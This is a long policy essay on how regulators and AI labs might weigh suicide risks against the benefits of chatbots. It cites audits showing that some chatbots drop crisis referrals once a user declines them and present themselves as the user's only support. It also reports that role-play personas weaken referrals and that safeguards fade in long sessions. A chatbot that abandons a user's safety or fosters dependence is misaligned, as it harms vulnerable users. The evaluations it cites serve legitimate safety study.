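A regulator can mistakenly approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. Conventional trials limit the chance of the first mistake to 2.5%, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) argues that the limit should depend on how much each mistake would harm patients. By the paper's calculations, it should be 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly.

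*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, shows how the method works. On a scale where death is 1, Montazerhodjat and Lo put the harm per patient of wrongly approving a drug at 0.07, based on the harm that medical treatment does in the United States. They set the harm of wrongly rejecting a drug at the severity of the disease, which was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assumed the drug had an even chance of working before the trial, then looked for the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm, including harm to trial participants and harm from the delay for everyone else.

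The approach is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. The resulting rule is to approve a drug when:

probability that it works > cost of wrongly approving / (cost of wrongly approving + cost of wrongly rejecting)

With those inputs, a drug for pancreatic cancer needs only a 9% probability of working, while one for prostate cancer needs about 58%.

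The same reasoning applies to the chatbot with 10 million users. Suppose it either has no effect on suicide, so users gain 10,000 QALYs, or raises the risk by half. In the second case, it causes 700 deaths, which cost 28,000 QALYs, for a net loss of 18,000. Allowing it is the better bet if the probability that it is dangerous is below:

10,000 / (10,000 + 18,000) ≈ 36%

If the gains are a tenth as large, the limit falls to 3.6%. So a regulator who demands near-certainty that a chatbot is safe is assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that its benefits are tiny.

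Critics often call the starting probability subjective. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials instead treats it as information from before the study. That works well for a drug whose maker has already run smaller trials. But there is so little earlier information about chatbots and suicide that two reasonable people could start at 5% and 50%. They should publish the decision that follows from each starting probability.

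### Whether small gains can add up to a life

All these calculations let many small benefits outweigh a few deaths. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon devised a case that challenges this. Equipment has fallen on a technician in a television transmitter room and is giving him painful shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Most people think the rescuers should free him immediately, however large the audience. But if the viewers' pleasures add up, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there.

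Scanlon's original explanation came from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person can object only on their own behalf, and no viewer has a complaint as serious as the technician's. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) quotes Scanlon admitting that he found this the least satisfactory part of his book.

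Scanlon has since changed his mind. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he calls it a mistake to rule out adding people's interests together, partly because a rescuer should save five people from drowning rather than one. He now asks which interests are relevant to a particular decision. For example, the number of viewers matters when a television company schedules maintenance, but not when it decides whether to free the technician. Scanlon admits he has no general account of relevance or of when many lesser burdens outweigh a greater one.

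On this view, it matters what the chatbot's users gain. Relief from months of depression can much more plausibly be weighed against a death than a slightly more pleasant evening can. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 QALYs go to 50,000 people who gain 0.12 each, and the other 4,000 go to 450,000 people who gain about three days of full health each. A regulator who counts only the larger gains gets a break-even point of 150 deaths, or a relative risk of 1.11 instead of 1.18. Reporting both figures would show how much the decision depends on the smallest benefits.

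Derek Parfit, another philosopher, explained such cases differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most people would spare one person 100 days of pain rather than spare many others 10 days each. But if everyone faced 100 days, it would seem better to spare each of them 10 than to spare one person all 100. Parfit concluded that small benefits can add up, but that people who are worse off have stronger claims. For chatbots, that would mean giving extra weight to both benefits and harms to severely distressed users.

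Fried (2015) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation, and that the others work only in a few unusual cases. Ordinary life is full of activities, such as driving, that benefit many people and predictably kill a few. Contractualists usually defend driving on the grounds that, before anyone knows who will die, each person can expect to gain more than they risk.

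That test gives different answers for different chatbot users. If the chatbot raises everyone's suicide risk by 10%, an average user loses 0.00056 QALYs in expectation and gains 0.001, so accepting the risk is reasonable. Someone with a one in 200 chance of dying by suicide loses 0.02 QALYs in expectation. Unless that person gains at least 20 times as much as the average user, they have good reason to object, however much everyone else benefits.

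### Known victims and statistical ones

People tend to care more about a named victim than about a predicted death. This skews the comparison for chatbots, because some people who died are named in lawsuits, but nobody can identify most of the people who would have died without the product.

Sometimes, though, it is right to treat a known person differently. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines a city that lets ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people accept that policy but would reject one that forbade the driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if braking meant that the five patients died. Similarly, a company might be justified in offering a chatbot that carries a small risk for everyone, but that would not justify ignoring a user who has just described a plan to die.

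Concern for known people can also go too far. In another case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 100 workers are in a field with one hidden mine. Someone can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. If they don't, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad. If a certain loss to an identified person always took priority over each worker's 1% risk, that person could refuse to disarm the mine, which seems wrong. The injury is no less real because no one can predict who will suffer it, and the same is true of the deaths that a chatbot might cause or prevent next year.

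### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

The net-benefit formula treats one death caused and one death prevented as cancelling out. Many people reject this, because they think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. A decision maker who agrees can multiply the deaths caused by a weight, k:

weighted balance = deaths prevented − k × deaths caused

If a chatbot prevents five deaths and causes three, the balance is +2 when k is 1, but −1 when k is 2. It changes sign when k is about 1.67. An unlimited k would rule out any vaccine that ever killed anyone, however many lives it saved, and few people would accept that.

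The distinction is also hard to apply to chatbots. If a model fails to interrupt a dangerous conversation, its maker may call that an omission, but the maker also designed a product that keeps talking. A legislature that bans a chatbot is acting too, and it shares some responsibility if someone who relied on the chatbot then dies. The distinction gives companies a strong reason to fix replies that endanger people, but much less support to the idea that banning a product is always blameless.

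### Consent and users too young to give it

Adults take many risks that a regulator would not choose for them, and one could argue that chatbot users who have read a warning have accepted the danger. Scanlon tested this idea by imagining a city that has to remove hazardous waste. Officials warn everyone to stay indoors, but one curious resident climbs the barriers and damages her lungs. In his view, the city has not wronged her, because it gave her a good enough opportunity to avoid the harm.

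A sentence in the terms of service gives people a much weaker opportunity to consent to the risk. Someone may accept the terms while using the chatbot to plan a holiday, then first confide in it a year later, during a crisis that makes it hard to weigh any risk. To rely on consent, a company would need to warn people when the danger arises and offer them another source of support.

In a variant of the waste case, officials know that fewer people would be hurt if they removed the waste secretly, because warnings attract curious people. Contractualists still favour the warnings, since hiding the danger fails to treat people as responsible adults. By the same reasoning, a lab should disclose a known risk to adults even if that deters some people who would have benefited.

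Children are less able to judge such risks, so their agreement can't carry the same weight. Medicine usually relies on parental consent and separate evidence about children. But requiring parental consent would exclude some of the young people who most need support, such as those whose parents are the source of their distress. In McBain and colleagues' survey, most of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice had told nobody. A ban also affects children without their consent. A regulator should therefore estimate the benefits and harms for children separately instead of assuming that the benefits are zero, although these points don't show that companion apps are suitable for children.

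### Precaution and the value of better evidence

Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against serious or irreversible harm before they have full proof of it. The moderate form supports cheap safeguards even if nobody has yet shown that they help. The strictest form would forbid any product that might cause deaths, but it gives no clear answer here because withdrawing a chatbot might also cause deaths.

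How cautious a regulator is should depend partly on how much harm waiting would do. Pausing RotaShield between rotavirus seasons did little harm. American officials left GLP-1 drugs on sale during a much longer investigation, when stopping treatment would have harmed many patients. Pausing AI emotional support would do little harm to people with good alternatives and much more to people with none.

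Decision analysts can estimate how much it is worth to find out the truth before making a lasting choice. Return to the chatbot that either gains 10,000 QALYs a year or loses 18,000, and suppose there is a 30% chance that it is dangerous:

expected value of allowing it = 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 18,000 = 1,600 QALYs a year

If a study revealed the truth, the regulator could allow the chatbot only if it was safe:

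expected value with full knowledge = 0.7 × 10,000 = 7,000 QALYs a year

The knowledge is therefore worth 5,400 QALYs a year. The next table compares four policies over five years, assuming a study takes one year and gives a definite answer.

| Policy | Expected QALYs over five years |
|---|---|
| Ban it without a study | 0 |
| Allow it without a study | 8,000 |
| Suspend it during the study, then decide | 28,000 |
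| Allow it during the study, then decide | 29,600 |

In this example, running the study matters far more than whether the chatbot stays available in the meantime. With a 40% chance of danger, suspending the chatbot during the study would be slightly better than keeping it available, at 24,000 QALYs against 22,800. Real studies give less definite answers, so these figures are upper limits. A suspension could also make the study harder, because investigators couldn't observe ordinary use.

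More evidence isn't always worth the delay. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug would have about 1,000 patients in each group, compared with about 2,400 for prostate cancer, because delay harms pancreatic cancer patients more. They also argue that a trial should be larger when its result will affect more people. By that reasoning, a chatbot with a billion users justifies far larger studies than any published so far.

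Evidence is most valuable before a choice that nobody can undo. A lab can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the lab's own servers, although it can't reverse any deaths that happen before then. If the lab publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The lab should therefore demand stronger evidence of safety before publishing the weights than before giving a small group of users access it can revoke.

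## Choosing between a ban, limits and open use

Someone who has weighed the deaths against the benefits still has to choose a restriction, and restrictions have side effects. A warning can scare off people the product would have helped, and an age limit can send teenagers to a product with no safeguards. The table lists the options from least to most restrictive.

| Option | Harm it targets | Users who may lose |
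|---|---|---|
| Warning | Uninformed or excessive use | People it deters from support that would have helped |
| Crisis referral | A crisis in which nobody steps in | People who feel rejected and stop talking |
| Limits on personas or session length | Dependence, isolation, delusions that grow in long conversations | People with nobody else to talk to, especially at night |
| Age limit | Harm to children | Teenagers with no alternative, and adults mistaken for teenagers |
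| Clinician supervision | Missed danger signs and bad advice | People who can't get a clinician or are afraid to tell one |
| Approval before sale | Unsafe or useless products | Anyone who would have benefited during the wait |
| Prohibition | Every harm the product does | Everyone it would have helped, and those who switch to something worse |

No published study appears to have measured whether a ban, limits or open use reduces suicides among chatbot users. The evidence comes from medicines, tests of chatbots' replies and what users say about chatbots.

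### Warnings

A warning leaves the choice with the user. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its strongest, for antidepressants prescribed to children and teenagers. It had pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients and found that about 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo, or one extra case for every 50 patients. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. A larger pooled analysis, published in *JAMA* in 2007, found one extra case for every 143 patients. It also found that for every ten depressed patients treated, one more improved than would have on a placebo.

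Doctors then prescribed fewer antidepressants. In 2014, a team led by Christine Lu at Harvard analyzed records from 11 American health plans. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below its earlier trend among adolescents and 24% below among young adults, whom the 2004 warning did not cover. Over the same period, one category of medical emergency, which the team used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, rose 22% above trend in adolescents and 34% in young adults. Deaths by suicide did not measurably change.

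Catherine Barber and two colleagues, also at Harvard, replied that the stand-in was a poor measure of suicide attempts because it missed many of them and included accidents. They cited national data showing no rise in attempts among young people. Stephen Soumerai, one of Lu's co-authors, led a 2024 review in *Health Affairs* that concluded that the best-designed studies consistently pointed to harm from the warnings. The fall in prescribing is well established, but the rise in suicide attempts is much less certain because the evidence for it depends on how researchers count attempts and on what else changed in those years.

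The evidence is clearer for varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, because a large trial eventually tested its safety warning. After reports of suicidal behaviour and other psychiatric reactions, the FDA gave varenicline a boxed warning in 2009 and required its maker to investigate. The resulting trial, EAGLES, randomly assigned 8,144 smokers, about half of whom had a history of psychiatric illness, to varenicline, the drug bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo.

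| Result in EAGLES | Varenicline | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe psychiatric events, no psychiatric history | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Moderate or severe psychiatric events, psychiatric history | 6.5% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Not smoking from week 9 to week 24 | 21.8% | 15.7% | 9.4% |

Among people with a psychiatric history, the difference between varenicline and placebo was small enough to be due to chance. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016, seven years after imposing it. Ten of its 19 advisers had voted to remove the warning, while the others wanted to keep or reword it. Some advisers worried that trial sites had recorded psychiatric symptoms inconsistently. The trial enrolled only people whose psychiatric condition was stable, and it was far too small to rule out a rise in suicides.

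If the warning led 1,000 smokers to use a patch instead of varenicline, EAGLES suggests that about 61 fewer of them would have stopped smoking by week 24. Some of those 61 would have died early as a result. Their deaths would not have appeared in any database of reported drug harms, because those reports are about drugs that patients took.

Both of these warnings worked largely through doctors, who read labels and change what they prescribe. Chatbot users have no prescriber, so a warning on the screen would probably deter and protect fewer people. At an FDA committee meeting on AI therapy, recorded in FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), speakers doubted that warnings would do much. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research charity, thought that patients who avoid therapy were unlikely to heed them. Tom Maddox, a member of the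 committee, argued that reminding people they are talking to a machine cannot overcome their tendency to trust it, and that regulators may need to limit what the machine can do.

### Crisis referral, and users who decline it

Referral to a crisis line is the safeguard companies and legislators turn to most often, and chatbots now almost always offer it at least once. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts. The chatbot referred the user to outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% it did so in its first reply.

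The simulated user then declined the referral, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and declined again each time the chatbot recommended outside help, up to ten times. After being refused, Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the recommendation an average of 0.01 times per conversation, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.94 times. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. After the refusals, the user changed the subject to medieval history to see whether the chatbot would bring up the danger again.

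The next table shows how often four of the chatbots did certain things. The first three columns of figures cover replies to a refusal, and the last covers replies after the change of subject.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked what stood in the way of getting help | Asked about safety after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
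| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 90.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% |

These percentages are not fully comparable, because a chatbot that kept referring the person to outside help received up to ten refusals, while one that stopped received no more. Ranking the chatbots by persistence alone would also be a mistake. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its advice but almost never asked whether the person was safe, while Claude Opus 5.5 asked every time but dropped the advice. Across all 17 chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it, a question that volunteers training in suicide prevention learn to ask.

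The chatbots that gave up soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. Claude Opus 5, for example, answered one refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer version was less persistent, though both versions in the two Claude lines showed almost no persistence. A regulator who approved a chatbot for its crisis behaviour would therefore have to retest it after each update.

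Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and safety software that a consumer app may add. They also used a script, whereas a person might soften or change their mind. Their audit can't show which response keeps people alive, and they say nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

People in crisis often don't call a crisis line when given the number. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, often because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening someone. The paper also cites earlier research in which crisis lines reduced callers' immediate risk, but few people called after seeing the number in search results. Suppose a chatbot gives the number to 1,000 suicidal users and 50 of them call. The company can't do much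 better at showing the number, since everyone already sees it, but doubling the share who call would reach another 50 people. Ajmani and colleagues therefore propose judging a chatbot by whether it leaves the person readier to take a helpful step, such as contacting someone, and less likely to act on a dangerous intention.

A referral can also do harm if the user experiences it as being turned away. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health workers to rate scenarios in which a chatbot declined to engage or redirected the user. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, the average rating was 3.6 from users and 4.1 from mental health workers. Across both groups, the average was 3.5 for effects in the first few hours and 4.1 for effects over days or months. The scenarios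 came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so the actual effects are probably somewhat better than these ratings. But if a blunt refusal does the most harm in the first few hours, that harm comes when a suicidal person is in most danger.

### Limits on personas and session length

Companion apps let a chatbot play a character, and this seems to weaken its safeguards. For *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) wrote 840 messages expressing 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity, from none upwards, and sent them to eight language models. Every model recommended professional help much more often when a message mentioned even a mild symptom. But when the researchers first told the models to play a fictional character, referrals fell substantially. The character descriptions were copied from Character.AI, where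 each character had more than 100 million chats.

This supports a narrow rule that a chatbot must drop the character when a user describes a crisis. It supports banning characters altogether less strongly, because a ban would take away something many adults enjoy to fix a failure that occurs in a small share of conversations. Benson and colleagues also don't assume that more referrals are always better, since a person who mentions one bad night's sleep may not need a psychiatrist.

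Limits on session length might make chatbots safer. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and starting a new one might restore them. A break might also help someone whose delusions are growing through the night. But nobody seems to have published a trial of session limits for chatbots. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, but in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) consider such gentle reminders inadequate, particularly since companies profit from keeping users.

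Evidence from video games suggests that people find ways around time limits. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. A team led by David Zendle at the University of York analysed about seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards, although the data covered players of all ages, so the team could have missed a change among children. A strict limit on a chatbot could also cut someone off during a crisis. A lab could avoid that by exempting conversations that show signs of danger, but a user who wanted more time would soon learn how to trigger the exemption.

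### Age limits

Character.AI and OpenAI have chosen different policies for teenagers. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use its other features, such as making stories and videos. OpenAI let teenagers keep chatting but gave them a more restricted version of ChatGPT, now called ChatGPT for Teens. Under the plans it published in September 2025, software would estimate each user's age and apply the teenage rules if the age was uncertain. ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them even for a piece of fiction. Parents could link their accounts to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and receive an alert if their child seemed to be in acute distress.

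Character.AI's policy is the easier one to defend for a product that sells relationships, since its maker can't easily separate the comfort from the attachment. Excluding teenagers from a general-purpose chatbot would deprive them of far more, because they also need it for homework. But the safety of ChatGPT for Teens depends on its alerts, and testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute found that many never reached a parent. Alerts can also endanger a teenager whose parents are the source of the distress.

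Both policies depend on knowing who is under 18. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 users are minors, and software identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults as minors. These accuracy rates are invented.

minors restricted = 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000

adults restricted by mistake = 90,000 × 0.05 = 4,500

minors missed = 10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000

A third of the people under the rules for teenagers would be adults. An adult can usually prove their age with an identity document or a photograph, but someone who chose a chatbot because it was anonymous may prefer to stop using it. The 1,000 missed minors may include those most determined to keep talking to the chatbot.

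No published evaluation shows whether teenagers became safer after Character.AI's change, and many could simply have moved to another app.

### Clinician supervision

Supervision allowed the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab to return to the market after it had killed people. The FDA approved it in November 2004, after trials in which it cut relapses by about two-thirds. Three months later its makers stopped selling it, because two trial patients had developed the brain infection PML and one of them had died. Investigators then checked about 3,100 people who had taken the drug in trials and found three cases in all, about one in 1,000. Many patients asked for the drug back, and in 2006 the FDA's advisers unanimously recommended its return.

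Natalizumab went back on sale in June 2006 under strict conditions. In the United States, only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle it, every patient had to enrol, and a nurse had to ask about new symptoms before each monthly infusion. Even so, by early 2012, 212 of the about 99,600 people worldwide who had taken the drug had developed PML, and 46 of those had died. The rate of PML, 2.1 per 1,000, was twice the original estimate.

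But investigators had learned which patients were most at risk. The rate was 0.09 per 1,000 or less among patients whose blood showed no past infection with a common virus. It was 11.1 per 1,000 among those who had been infected, had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs and had used natalizumab for more than two years. Doctors could now steer high-risk patients to other drugs and reassure the rest. A permanent ban would have prevented the 46 deaths, but it would also have led to many relapses, and nobody would have discovered that most of the risk fell on a group doctors could identify.

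Chatbots lack two safeguards that made this possible. Natalizumab patients had to see a nurse every month, and a blood test could identify most of those in danger. There is no such test for suicide risk, and most people who confide in a chatbot do so alone.

Supervising purpose-built products is more practical, and the FDA has begun to try it. Its TEMPO pilot programme lets selected companies offer digital health products without prior authorization while they collect data on the results. MedTech Dive reported that one participant, the London company Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent, under a clinician's supervision. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, the sessions last 20 minutes, and patients must be on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people. SonderMind,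 another participant, plans an app to accompany therapy or medication, but the app is not meant for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

Supervision is also expensive. In the Therabot trial, staff read every message in close to real time. Suppose a million people use a chatbot every day and software flags 1% of them for a clinician, who spends ten minutes on each:

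clinician time = 10,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 1,670 hours a day

That would keep more than 200 clinicians busy for eight hours every day. At the FDA meeting, one committee member asked how regulators could stop companies from assigning too few staff to meet such a rule. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association added that clinicians often ignore alerts that arrive too frequently. A clinician nominally responsible for thousands of conversations may protect the company more than the patients.

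### Approval before sale

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to judge generative AI products that treat or diagnose mental illness. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on widely available tools, so ChatGPT was largely outside its scope. According to the FDA summary, the committee considered a series of hypothetical products.

The least risky was a prescription chatbot that gives therapy to adults with major depression who are not seeing a therapist. Members thought it could shorten waits and reach more people, but worried about missed signs of danger, bad advice, overuse and performance that changes over time. They wanted trials with tougher comparisons than a waitlist, fewer exclusions, and a count of how often the chatbot missed an emergency. They favoured starting with close clinician oversight and relaxing it in steps.

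Members were much more worried about selling the same chatbot without a prescription. They would consider it for people who already had a diagnosis, but only in mild cases and with evidence as strong as for supervised use. A chatbot that diagnosed depression on its own would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts, which they believed current AI could not do reliably. They saw the greatest risk in a product that diagnosed and treated several conditions. For people aged 21 or under, they wanted large trials in that age group and continuous clinician oversight even for a prescribed product, and they were strongly uncomfortable with any use without a prescription.

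The FDA has not authorized any generative AI device since then, for mental health or anything else, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive some time after August 2026. By then the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use other kinds of AI. It also continues to clear more conventional mental health software. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that in October the agency cleared a prescription smartphone treatment for people with schizophrenia to use alongside outpatient care.

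Rules for generative AI are still some way off. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released in August 2026, is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. In it, the FDA raises the idea of testing these products somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with exams followed by supervised practice. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The comment period, which closed on 19 October, drew hundreds of responses (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

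### Two randomized trials, or a wellness product

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, wants the FDA to require at least two well-designed randomized trials before anyone sells a therapy chatbot. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026), from the group's newsletter, suggests comparing the chatbot with licensed therapists or with drug treatment. The statistical case for a second trial is strong. If a useless product has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, its chance of passing two independent ones is:

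0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

Michael Abrams of Public Citizen told the committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates their problems later. He also feared that a company could use an FDA authorization to avoid compensating injured users. In his view, children and adolescents should not use autonomous therapy chatbots until trials have shown that the chatbots are safe and effective in adults.

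Two trials of the usual size would still be too small to detect rare deaths, and the company may want to replace the underlying model before the results appear. Blinding is also difficult, because people can usually tell whether they are talking to a chatbot. Law360 reported that Pamela Scott, an FDA official, asked for advice on blinding, since the agency normally expects double-blind trials of digital mental health treatments that don't use AI.

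The opposing view is that many of these products are closer to a self-help book than to a drug. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) explains that the FDA already makes similar distinctions. An app that sends daily motivational tips is not a medical device. An app that teaches a daily skill to people with diagnosed anxiety is a device, but the FDA considers it low-risk and chooses not to enforce its rules. An app that provides therapy for a specific psychiatric disorder needs review before sale.

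Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, asked the committee to confirm that generative AI wellness products can count as low-risk. He argued that people turn to AI because they can't get care, that existing rules already cover the main dangers, and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. His company would benefit directly from that classification, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. Requiring trials would delay access, which would harm people who have no other help.

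Zuckerman's reply seems to me the strongest made at the meeting. It was that the categories overlap, because someone can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Unlike a self-help book, a wellness chatbot answers when a user writes about wanting to die, and its maker's promise not to treat depression does not affect who uses it.

The experts whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed were also divided. Some accepted a chatbot that, like a nutritional supplement, comes with modest claims and little risk, while others thought that irresponsible. The paper also describes how Woebot, an early therapy chatbot once available in more than 120 countries, took the stricter route and shut down while seeking FDA approval. It closed partly because the agency had not worked out how to regulate it and partly because it was competing with language models whose makers sought no approval.

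### Prohibition, and how three states wrote their laws

Legislators in 37 American states introduced nearly 126 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Illinois has enacted a law that restricts a service, California one that mainly requires safeguards (SB 243), and New York one that bans particular behaviour towards children.

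| | Illinois | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Covers | Therapy | Companion chatbots | Companion chatbots talking to under-18s |
| Main rules | AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, even if the patient consents | Disclose that it is AI, refer suicidal users to crisis services; for known minors, suggest a break every three hours and block sexual content | A dozen banned features, including claims to be a real person with emotions, flattery, sexual content and encouraging secrecy |
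| Enforcement | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation | Injured users can sue | The attorney general can seek damages, closure of the chatbot and destruction of data |

Illinois still lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork and similar support. State officials argued that patients deserve care from qualified people. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Slingshot AI had responded by blocking its app Ash in the state. The company told people who tried to download it that "misguided legislation" had banned such apps while leaving unregulated chatbots alone. The company had a point, since most people who confide in AI use general-purpose chatbots, which remain available under the law. The law does stop companies from selling an untested product as a therapist, which is a worthwhile but much smaller achievement.

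SB 243 covers more of the relevant conversations because its definition of a companion chatbot depends partly on whether the product can meet a user's social needs. Lawyers can still dispute whether a general-purpose chatbot qualifies. Nearly every chatbot in Nepal and colleagues' audit already provided the law's central safeguard in its first reply, and the law does not specify what should happen when the user declines it. In September 2026, California added a law that requires developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they addressed those risks and submit to an independent audit.

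New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes further in regulating how a chatbot talks. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called it the strongest such law in the country, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, objected that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it is hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. If a chatbot tells a frightened 15-year-old that it won't leave, it could be claiming a relationship with the child or only keeping the child talking until someone can help. A cautious company could avoid the risk of breaking the law by making its chatbot colder with every minor, including those in a crisis.

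## How lawsuits over individual deaths shape policy

Several of the laws and company policies described above followed lawsuits over the deaths of individual children. The process usually starts with a complaint that quotes the child's conversations with a chatbot. Reporters quote the complaint, a committee invites the parents to testify, the company announces new safeguards, and legislators cite the death when they propose a law. All of this can happen before a court tests the complaint's allegations.

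### From Megan Garcia's complaint to a California law

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, mainly one based on a queen from *Game of Thrones*, and had fallen in love with it. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The last column of the table gives each event's known connection to her lawsuit.

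| Date | Event | Connection to the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, and Character.AI announces safety changes the same day | The company says some changes were already in place |
| January 2025 | A California senator introduces SB 243, on companion chatbots | He cites Sewell's death in support of it |
| 21 May 2025 | A judge lets most of the lawsuit go ahead | Part of the case |
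| 16 September 2025 | Garcia testifies to a US Senate subcommittee | She cites her complaint and the ruling |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 | Garcia had campaigned for it |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s | The company cites news reports and regulators' questions |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | Part of the case |

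The link between Garcia's lawsuit and the Senate hearing is the best documented. Her written testimony (Garcia, 2025) refers senators to her complaint, the company's motion to dismiss it and the judge's order. The link to SB 243 is also on record, since the bill's author, Steve Padilla, appeared with Garcia and used her son's death to argue for the bill. The case therefore helped him make his argument, though he might have passed a similar bill without it.

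Character.AI's own changes are harder to attribute to the lawsuits. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) lists pop-ups directing users to mental health resources among the changes made "in the wake of the lawsuits". But on the day Garcia sued, Character.AI said it had already introduced its suicide-prevention pop-up. It might have added the pop-up because it knew about Sewell's death, or because any company in its position would have.

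Fortune (2026) reports that Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors "amid mounting lawsuits" and that its safety changes may also protect it from further legal action. The company's announcement mentioned press reports and regulators but not the lawsuits. The day before the announcement, two US senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. The lawsuits had prompted much of the press coverage, so they probably contributed to the ban, but nobody outside the company can say whether it would have happened without them.

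### OpenAI's changes after the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI moved faster after Adam Raine's parents sued, but some of its work had begun earlier.

| Date | Event | Connection to the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI announces reminders to take a break | Three weeks before the lawsuit |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue, and OpenAI promises parental controls | OpenAI refers to recent cases of people in crisis, without naming Adam |
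| 16 September 2025 | Adam's father testifies at the same hearing as Garcia, and OpenAI publishes plans to estimate users' ages | The testimony is about Adam; OpenAI's plans are linked only by timing |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | It had promised them on the day of the lawsuit |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI describes changes to how ChatGPT handles distress | Timing only |
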